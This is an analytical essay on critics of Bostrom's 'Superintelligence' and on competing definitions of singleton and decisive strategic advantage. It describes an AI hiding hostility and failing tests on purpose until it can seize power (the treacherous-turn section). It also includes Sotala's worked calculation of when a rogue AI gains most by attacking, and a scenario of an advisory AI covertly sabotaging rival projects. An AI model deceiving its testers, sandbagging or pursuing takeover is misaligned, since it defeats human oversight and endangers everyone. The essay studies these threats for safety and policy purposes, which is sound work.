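Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building an open-source system called OpenCog, accepted more of the case than the other critics did. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) boils down the view of Bostrom and Yudkowsky to six claims:

1. Superintelligence is very likely possible under known physics.
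2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. People will mostly be unable to predict how such a machine develops.
4. A human-level AI that is free to modify itself will probably drift away from the friendly goals it started with.
5. It will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.
6. Quite likely, the human race will then come to an end.

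Goertzel tended to agree with the first four, agreed partly with the fifth and largely rejected the sixth. He also accepted Bostrom's view of speed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level machines in 2029 and a general transformation of the world in 2045, but Goertzel expected a much shorter interval. He agreed with Bostrom that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is small compared with the difference between either of them and a superintelligence.

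Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel replied that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and asked which goals would be likely in practice. He argued that engineers will build a mind, teach it and work with it rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and that its later versions will develop from that start.

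Goertzel also objected to Bostrom's claim that a "wide range" of agents would seek things like resources and self-preservation. He asked whether that meant 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent, and said nobody knew enough to give even a rough figure. He compared the claim to a dog predicting that all future super-dogs would mostly want meat, sex and running around in fields.

Goertzel added an argument from competition. An AI that may build any successor it likes has more designs to choose from than one that may build only successors that continue its own identity, so it will probably win a contest between them. This counts against Omohundro's prediction that advanced machines will protect themselves and their goals. But it is hardly reassuring, because a contest won by whatever builds the strongest successor, whether or not that successor keeps anything of its predecessors, looks a lot like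 the harmful evolution that Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent. Goertzel avoided this conclusion only because he thought a simple contest between powerful AIs was not very likely.

Goertzel's broadest complaint was that Bostrom moves from "possible" to "quite likely" without giving enough reasons. He thought the chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" shows only that doom is plausible. He added that Bostrom never states outright that AI developed in the ordinary way would probably kill everyone. That is roughly true, although the forecast in chapter 6 comes close for a superintelligence without peers or effective safety measures. Goertzel himself thought the odds of such a catastrophe were "not that high", but he also gave no argument for a particular number and admitted that he could not prove his view.

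### Secret projects and open ones

Goertzel's sharpest criticism is of Bostrom's remedy. Bostrom suggests that scientists on an international superintelligence project might have to live in isolation, with a single vetted channel to the outside world. He adds that the project could in principle be sponsored by all of humanity and employ only one scientist. Goertzel called this attitude "vanguardism" and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who expected that the people with guns and money would control the chosen few and use their AI against everyone else.

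Tsegaye's objection matters because a project with a monopoly on superintelligence might well have a decisive strategic advantage. Isolating the scientists would reduce the risk that someone steals their work, but it would not address the intentions of the governments that guard them.

Goertzel preferred open-source development, partly because it would probably produce several AIs in different places, which would have to coordinate. He guessed this would prevent disasters better than a single project could. He conceded that terrorists or a dictator could copy the code, but suspected they would progress more slowly than the world's developers working together.

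Open code would keep any one project from getting far ahead through secret discoveries. It would help less if the leader's advantage came from computing power, since a small group with the right program but few computers could not run it at a large company's scale.

In 2012 Goertzel had himself proposed a form of central control, an "AGI Nanny". This temporary AI would protect people from dangerous technologies while they developed more advanced AI at a measured pace. He accepted that it would be a kind of police state, but hoped it would be a compassionate one. If it could overrule every government on these matters, it would be close to a singleton for as long as it lasted. His disagreement with Bostrom was therefore partly about who should build such a system and how openly.

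### Tests that an AI might pass on purpose

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, reduced Bostrom's argument to three premises: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, it could have almost any final goal, and it would probably seek resources that people need. Danaher thought all three were open to plausible criticism, but he did not pursue those criticisms and instead examined how Bostrom deals with one objection.

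One objection is that engineers could keep an AI in a closed, simulated environment, test it many times, and release it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom answers with what he calls the treacherous turn. A hostile AI that understood its position would behave well while it was weak and attack once nobody could stop it. It might even fail some tests on purpose, to avoid alarming anyone "before it has grown strong enough to attain a decisive strategic advantage". In this passage, at least, the AI gains the advantage after the period of hiding. The takeover scenario in chapter 6 leaves that order unclear.

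Danaher compared Bostrom's argument to one in an old debate about God. Atheists point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying in a forest fire that nobody sees. They infer that it probably serves none, and argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to make that inference, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom likewise argues that seeming safe is not enough to show that an AI is safe, because a superintelligence might have plans that people cannot follow.

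Critics say the sceptical theists' reply has serious consequences for moral decisions. Someone who finds a dying child tied to a tree ought to help, but a sceptical theist cannot rule out that the suffering is necessary for some greater good, and so may not know what to do. Danaher looked for a similar problem in Bostrom's argument. If an AI can hide its intelligence, some existing system may already be hiding it. His examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz.

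Danaher drew two opposite conclusions and did not choose between them. The first is that this suspicion is absurd, so Bostrom should drop or revise it and engineers should go on trusting careful tests. Danaher compared it to David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically correct but which everyone sensibly ignores. The second is that Bostrom is right and should be far more worried than he is, in which case people should halt all AI research and hope that no machine has already become dangerous.

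Danaher also gave a reason to take the second conclusion more seriously than its religious counterpart. Believers can treat all of creation as evidence about God, while engineers would see an AI only in artificial tests. He ended by asking how probable a scenario has to be before people should act on it.

Reasoning with probabilities leads to a position between the two conclusions. Suppose engineers believe there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is hostile, and that a safe AI always passes its tests. If a hostile AI would pass only a fifth of the time because it is too simple to recognize what the tests are for, a pass reduces the chance of hostility to about 2 percent. If a more sophisticated hostile AI would pass nine times out of ten, a pass reduces the chance only to about 9 percent. Passing is therefore much better evidence of safety for a simple program than for a sophisticated one.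 Engineers had little reason to suspect Watson, which showed no sign of being able to plan a deception.

This also shows where the comparison with Hume fails, since the sun does not behave differently when astronomers are watching. Engineers still have to estimate how well an AI can deceive them, and the AI may conceal this ability too. Goertzel suggested starting with AIs well below human level and experimenting to find out when they turn on their makers and whether the relationship between them affects this.

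### When eighty AI researchers expected superintelligence

According to his critics, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level machines would arrive came from surveys of AI researchers. In response, Etzioni surveyed the fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for significant and sustained contributions to the field. He reported in MIT Technology Review (2016) that the association sent an anonymous question to 193 fellows in early March 2016 and that 80 replied, a response rate of 41 percent.

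The question defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, and attributed the definition to Bostrom's book. It then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results as percentages, from which the number of people who gave each answer can be calculated.

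| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni thought the results refuted Bostrom. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the book had made an impact because of its explanation of the danger, and that Etzioni had not addressed that explanation. Russell was one of the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years".

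The World Economic Forum article had already explained why someone might give that answer and still be worried. Its two authors expected human-level machines later than AI scientists usually do, but they wanted research to begin because they thought the safety problem, like climate change, would take several decades to solve.

The figures are also weaker evidence against Bostrom than Etzioni's use of them suggests. Three-quarters of those who replied thought that superintelligence would arrive at some point. The definition in the question is closer to the stricter one Bostrom gave in the 1990s than to the one in his 2014 book, which does not mention wisdom or social skills, so some fellows might have given an earlier date for the book's version. More than half the fellows did not answer, so the share of all 193 who thought superintelligence would never arrive could be anywhere from about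 10 percent, if none of the non-respondents held that view, to 69 percent, if all of them did.

In a survey about timing, "never" is the main answer that bears on decisive strategic advantage. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody can use it to dominate the world, though another technology might still give someone the means. The other answers are almost no evidence about how large a lead anyone would have. One fellow might expect a single laboratory to build a superintelligence over a weekend in 2050, while another might expect dozens of companies to get there together that year after thirty years of gradual progress. Both would tick "more than 25 years", although they disagree about whether anyone would gain a decisive advantage.

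A survey would be more useful if it asked both when machines will reach human level and when they will become superintelligent, because the difference is the length of the takeoff. Goertzel noted that many of the experts in Bostrom's surveys expected this gap to be significant, and that Bostrom expected a shorter one. But even a reliable estimate of the takeoff would have to be compared with the lag between the first project and the second.

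A late date does not make a decisive advantage less likely either. Governments would have more time to prepare, but the overhang of cheap hardware that Muehlhauser and Salamon described could also grow. Asking experts for their reasons is more informative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveys experts to find out why estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from Yann LeCun's near zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent.

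### Which steps the critics attacked

The table leaves out Etzioni because he wrote about timing, which is not one of the five parts of the case. A blank means the critic neither defended nor seriously contested that part.

| Critic | Speed | Lead | Power | Motive | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Accepts for the whole economy | Disputes | | | |
| Christiano | Doubts | Disputes | Doubts | | |
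| Davis | | | Disputes | Doubts | |
| Brundage | Doubts | Doubts | | Accepts | Finds the policies thin |
| Searle | | | | Disputes | |
| Goertzel | Accepts | | Accepts | Disputes | Disputes |
| Danaher | | Sets aside | | Sets aside | Questions |

Critics objected most to the claims about the lead and the motive. Two critics disputed each claim, and a third doubted it. Nobody in this group rejected a rapid rise in machine intelligence outright. Hanson expected the whole economy to grow extremely fast, and Goertzel expected a shorter takeoff than Kurzweil did. Only the objections to the lead bear directly on decisive strategic advantage, because a machine with harmless motives could still have one.

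None of these critics disputed the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson quoted Bostrom's use of the term and asked how one project could ever reach that position. Danaher wrote that the first superintelligence could gain the advantage "in virtue of being first". This leaves out Bostrom's condition that the gap to the next project must be large enough, but Danaher was summarizing and did not mean to redefine the term. None of the objections depended on how much superiority "complete world domination" requires or how long it has to last. The critics disagreed with Bostrom about how likely anyone was to gain such an advantage and what its holder would do with it.

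## What the definitions made clear and what they left vague

The first critics of *Superintelligence* argued about how likely a decisive strategic advantage was, which they could do without settling exactly what would count as one. Some cases are clear. A stable world republic is a singleton under every version of Bostrom's definition, and a state that could disarm all the others at the press of a button has a decisive strategic advantage on any reading. In harder cases, his versions differ or his wording leaves the answer unclear.

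### Five versions of the singleton

| When | What makes something a singleton | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | A power without external competition | |
| November 1998 | Global efficiency, whatever the goal | Adds efficiency; allows many separate minds |
| 2002 appendix and evolution paper | One independent decision-maker at the highest level | Drops efficiency; adds the idea of levels |
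| 2006 | One agency at the highest level, able to stop all threats and control its domain | Adds security against insiders, and control |
| 2014 | One agency at the global level, able to solve all major global coordination problems | Makes coordination the test; drops the two powers |

Bostrom's September 1998 wording would cover an emperor who had no foreign rivals but was losing a civil war. By November he was looking for efficiency, which would exclude the emperor because civil war is extremely wasteful. The powers Bostrom listed in 2006 also exclude the emperor, because he cannot stop a threat from inside.

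The 2014 definition gives different results from the 2006 one. A world federation that has ended arms races and overfishing, but whose members could break away next year, is a singleton under the 2014 definition because it can solve the major coordination problems today. It is not one under the 2006 definition because it cannot prevent threats to its own supremacy. In 2006 Bostrom also ruled out an Earth government with independent space colonies within reach, but the words "global level" in the 2014 definition would include it. He probably did not intend this, because the wise singleton in the next chapter of the 2014 book has no external opponents. Since some world orders meet only one of the definitions, his 2006 judgement that a singleton is more likely than not does not automatically apply to the 2014 concept.

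A singleton that only polices evolution is harder to classify. Diegocaleiro suggested it in Grace's reading group, and Christiano was not sure what it would mean. It fits the evolution paper best, because Bostrom wanted a singleton there to control evolution. The 2014 definition requires the ability to solve several problems, so this singleton would qualify if it could solve the others too, even if it chose not to.

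An agency that could only police evolution might not be possible. To change which ways of life succeed, it would have to tax or restrict the fastest-growing groups and stop any of them from becoming strong enough to refuse. That takes most of both powers on the 2006 list. A singleton can more easily have narrow aims than narrow powers, which may be why Christiano found the idea hard to picture.

Bostrom never made permanence part of the definition of a singleton. In 1998 he put it in the singleton thesis, and in 2006 he called it a possibility. Readers have added it to the definition anyway. In the post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale describes the singleton as a permanent world government and complains that Bostrom was vague about it. The complaint is partly fair, but a world government was only one of Bostrom's examples.

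Two online reference entries extend the concept in different ways. LessWrong's *Singleton* keeps the 2006 powers and adds that a singleton "doesn't have to support a civilization" and might obliterate it on coming to power. A machine alone on an empty Earth would qualify, since it would have no one to coordinate with. Under the EA Forum's entry, humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. This is closer to the November 1998 idea of efficiency, and a dictatorship whose ministers undid each other's work might not qualify.

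### From a decisive lead to a decisive strategic advantage

The 2014 definition replaced the two undefined phrases of 2006, "decisive technological advantage" and "decisive lead", with a single test of whether the advantages are enough for complete world domination, rather than only for doing harm. It also included advantages other than technology, and it dropped the idea of preventing others from catching up, the only part of the earlier wording about the future.

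The definitions mainly let people discuss the ability to dominate separately from how the holder acquired it. People who doubt an intelligence explosion can still ask whether someone might get far enough ahead by slower means. The EA Forum entry on "decisive strategic advantage" lists a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo whose title claims that a soft, or gradual, takeoff can still lead to such an advantage. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one of them, AIs make up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to build more of them and hand over more control. Sotala added that an AI that gained power gradually could still find a way to become much stronger suddenly.

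The definition also distinguishes the ability to dominate from the wish to do so and from lasting rule. Bostrom discussed separately whether the holder of such an advantage would want to dominate. He wrote of turning a temporary strategic advantage into a permanent singleton, so in his usage the advantage can be brief.

Later writers have joined these ideas again. In the singleton scenario of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), an agent keeps improving itself, seemingly without limit, until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which ties the idea to an intelligence explosion again. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, defines the advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale's definition requires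 both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than the actor's own, while the actor's own development continues.

He reasons that a weapon nobody would ever use is not much of an advantage. His example is a disease that kills 99 percent of people and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might be willing to use but a democracy would not. He also mentions the early Cold War, when some American officers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could strike back, and President Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths. Including willingness makes sense for deciding which groups to watch, but it gives odd results as a measure of how far ahead anyone is. A country with the same weapons throughout would lose its advantage when it elected a pacifist and regain it when it elected someone willing to use them.

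Another benefit of Bostrom's definition is that it applies equally to states, companies and machines, so the reading group could ask the same question about Pizarro, the United States in 1945 and a future laboratory. But it does not specify which of several possible holders has the advantage, against whom the advantage must hold, for how long, or how anyone could recognize it in advance.

### Catastrophe without victory

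Suppose an AI could release a plague that would end civilization, but the AI would then lose the power stations that keep it running. It would not have a decisive strategic advantage, because it could not rule the world after it stopped running, though this would make no practical difference to everyone else.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed a weaker term for cases like this. An AI has a *major strategic advantage* if it is strong enough, through technology or anything else, to pose what he calls a catastrophic risk, one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths. Sotala (2019), in the published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that studying only complete domination may be unwise.

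People can estimate what it takes to reach the lower threshold because it has precedents. Each world war killed more than ten million people, as did the 1918 influenza pandemic. Nobody has ever dominated the entire world, so there is no comparable precedent for that.

The new term refers to the capacity to do harm, though, so "advantage" is an odd word for it. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Several governments today therefore have a major strategic advantage at the same time. Sotala's term is little help with Bostrom's question of who would decide the future. It is better suited to judging how dangerous a machine could be long before it could rule the world.

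Such a machine would not have to be a superintelligence. Sotala discusses a "dumb" AI with only the abilities it needs, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. He argues that the AI has to excel only at dangerous abilities, and that this answers critics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. How good the AI must be depends on the world's defences, so it would need less skill in biological warfare if governments neglected vaccines.

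He also explains why an AI might attack long before it could be confident of winning. Suppose an AI's chance of success is 5 percent today and rises by 7 percentage points a month as it prepares, reaching 89 percent after a year. With no rival, it waits. Now add a second AI that has a 30 percent chance each month of moving first and shutting it out for good. If the first AI plans to attack after two months, it has a 49 percent chance of still being in the contest and then a 19 percent chance of winning, or about 9 percent overall. Attacking at once gives 5 percent, and waiting the full year gives about 1 percent. The best plan is therefore to attack after two months, even though that attack would have an 81 percent chance of failing.

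In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many half-finished systems reason in this way and do enormous damage before people contain them. None of them gains a decisive advantage, but the disorder could weaken governments and make the next uncontrolled AI harder to stop.

The EA Forum entry also distinguishes dominating the world from threatening to destroy it, but that sentence seems to be a late addition, since it is missing from a copy last edited in July 2023, nine years after Bostrom's book. By then, writers had often used the term for any AI powerful enough to be frightening.

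### System, project or sponsor

Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would probably give a decisive advantage to the project controlling it, and that the machine might hold the advantage itself. In one of Sotala's scenarios, it is hard to tell whether the project or the machine holds it. Google grows more powerful by following a strategy AI's recommendations, while code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google is the dominant power in the world. Officially the AI only gives advice, but if that advice has never been wrong, no manager will risk a career by rejecting it.

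The company's board holds the decisive strategic advantage if it could overrule the AI and keep its dominant position, and the AI holds it if the board would lose that position by disobeying. As long as the board and the AI agree, nobody can observe which of them holds it.

Control can also change hands without any change in the technology. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who had a superintelligence to himself for a few hours could use it to take over the world, or whether the leaders of a military coup could do so if they held it for a few days. A commenter on his post wondered whether the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, if they believed they had such an advantage, would use it or turn it over to the government. A laboratory that needs the consent of its government, its engineers and its cloud provider to do anything drastic may have a decisive advantage only jointly with them.

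Grace's case of one program with many owners raises the same problem on a larger scale. The 2006 definition is more useful here than the 2014 one, because Bostrom allowed shared values, together with everyone who held them, to count as an agency. If the copies would all side with one another against their owners, they hold the advantage, but only as a group, and if each would side with its owner, nobody holds it. Sotala's gradual takeover, in which companies and governments hand one function after another to various AIs until people depend on them, falls between these two cases. He lists it as a major strategic advantage, probably because no single party in it dominates the rest.

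### A month or a century

A laboratory might be far enough ahead to overpower everybody, but have a rival that will catch up in a month. By Bostrom's wording, its lead is decisive if it can overpower everybody within that month. Pimpale calls the time an actor needs to win the *breakout time*. A cyberattack that permanently crippled the rival's data centres might take days, while building an army of robots would take much longer, so a one-month lead could be decisive for the first plan but not the second.

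*Demonstrating Restraint* also requires that the laboratory be able to keep its position indefinitely. That rules out an advantage that gives only temporary control of the world, but it makes the claim nearly impossible to check, because nobody can observe whether a position lasts indefinitely.

Current strategic writing often claims both that a lead of months could be decisive and that an advantage could become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* many American officials and investors read, as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. It also quotes the view that, beyond some point, a leader may be able to hold its advantage indefinitely or even increase it. Both claims can be true only if a few months are long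 enough to build a lasting advantage, and the first claim is no evidence that they are.

At the other extreme is a firm that outgrows the world slowly. If it starts with 0.1 percent of world output and grows 10 percent a year relative to everyone else, it produces half of world output after about 72 years. There is no moment at which it takes over, and governments have seven decades to tax it or break it up. Even with half of world output, it might still be unable to defeat an army.

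RAND's report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) was written with this kind of case in mind. It defines the advantage as an economic situation in which gaps widen over time and the follower becomes less and less able to contest the leader's position. The definition does not depend on crossing a threshold on a single technical measure, so a two-fold lead that keeps growing would be more worrying than a five-fold lead that is shrinking.

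A summary by the report's author, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes simulations of a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. A run counted as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40 and 60 percent of runs met this test, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. That share reflects the assumptions the author chose to try, so it is not a probability, and the author does not present the results as calibrated forecasts.

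AI sped up AI progress in 96 percent of the runs that reached the threshold. In 82 of the 4,000 runs, or about 2 percent, the leader reached it by accumulation alone, almost always by spending its income on computing hardware that the follower could not match. The median time to the threshold was about 10 years when AI sped up AI progress and 14.5 years by accumulation alone. For two rivals that started level to be a hundred-fold apart after ten years, the ratio between them would have to grow by about 58 percent a year.

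The author then let the follower respond by slowing the leader's research and restricting its ability to expand. This prevented a decisive outcome in over 90 percent of the accumulation cases, even when the leader was already five times richer. With the same lead in the cases driven by AI improving itself, it worked 12 percent of the time. If "decisive" means that the other side can no longer stop the leader, the size of a lead is not enough to tell whether it is decisive.

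This is the most concrete attempt to measure the idea, but it measures something narrower than Bostrom's concept. The model has two blocs, leaves out allies and armies, and tracks only income.

### Decisive against whom

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how the leader compares with whoever is trying to stop it, although Bostrom's phrase "a level of technological and other advantages" suggests a fixed threshold. A few dozen machine guns might have conquered an empire in the year 1000 but would be little threat to a modern army.

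Confusing an advantage over today's systems with an advantage over a close rival can make a race look more winnable than it is. *Against racing to AGI* models AI progress as a series of capability levels, with current systems at level 1. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level the AI dominates everyone with a weaker system, but it may dominate only those still near level 1. If AI at level 10 overwhelms level 1 but not level 9, a country that reaches level 10 with a rival just behind has gained little, and the same is true at level 11. A single step would have to bring something exceptional, such as a new kind of weapon, to be decisive by itself.

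The definition also doesn't say whether two parties can hold the advantage at once. Suppose two states each have a weapon that could disarm all other countries, including the other state, if it struck first. Each could achieve complete world domination as long as the other did nothing. If that is enough to meet the definition, both have a decisive strategic advantage, even though each is vulnerable to a first strike by the other.

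For states, the most important opponent is a nuclear power that can retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the narrower term "decisive military advantage" and says that the leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* requires the leader to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, and notes that the technical conditions for this are demanding. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) goes further and redefines decisive strategic advantage as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents.

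Suppose a state could destroy 990 of its opponent's 1,000 warheads in a surprise attack but would have to expect retaliation with the other ten.

| Definition | Is the attacker's advantage decisive? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Unclear; it depends on whether ruling a world after ten nuclear strikes is "complete" domination |
| *Scenarios and branch points* | No, since one possible move has no countermeasure |
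| *The Manhattan Trap* | Only if threatening to fire the ten is no longer credible |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | Only if the harm from the ten would be acceptable, and the attacker could then keep its position |
| Pimpale | Only if its leaders might plausibly go ahead, and could then stop all rival technology |

The strictest version is also flawed. A small island with a perfect shield would satisfy it, because the island could counter everything its opponents could do, even though it would not dominate anyone.

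Pimpale's analysis of deterrence is more useful for a case like this. Mutual assured destruction works if leaders are able and willing to order a second strike, if enough weapons survive to carry it out, and if the damage would matter to the attacker. An attack that kills the leadership removes the first condition, and destroying every missile silo and submarine removes the second. Missile defences or shelters would remove the third, which also fails if the attacker does not care about dying. Deterrence can still work against an attacker whose advantage leaves all three conditions intact. Analysts can examine these conditions in peacetime, for example by estimating how many submarines a navy can track.

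### Knowing in advance

Outsiders may still be unable to see whether a lead is decisive in the relevant sense. Pimpale separates capabilities that still work after the holder reveals them, like a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only in secret, like a drone swarm that a laboratory has hidden from its government, which could neutralize the swarm if it found out. A covert advantage therefore lasts only while the people it threatens don't know about it, so they cannot measure it beforehand. Covert capabilities also do more harm, because the holder cannot use them as a threat and must attack.

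Pimpale is more hopeful about predicting the method. He expects early superintelligence to develop weapons that people already foresee within the next 20 to 50 years before it develops anything wholly unknown, because the foreseen weapons are easier to build. He cites the novelist H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. One successful prediction, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence, since novelists of the period also imagined many weapons that never appeared. But it is still worth listing the known routes and checking what each one needs, because a government can watch for enriched uranium or a large drone factory.

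An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may not know that it has one. A new weapon can fail the first time anyone uses it, and Pimpale thinks that an actor nearly certain of victory would take the first workable opportunity rather than risk letting its rivals catch up. In practice, the actor would be relying on an estimate of its chances.

Rivals also act on estimates. Foreign governments may fear that the United States would use such an advantage to threaten their country's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls "trampling." Pimpale describes an argument that governments with this fear would attack or sabotage the leading project before it gained the advantage. The vagueness of the term matters here because a government that thinks a decisive advantage means being able to destroy others will expect one years earlier than a government that thinks it means safety from all retaliation.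 It will therefore feel pressure to strike that much sooner.
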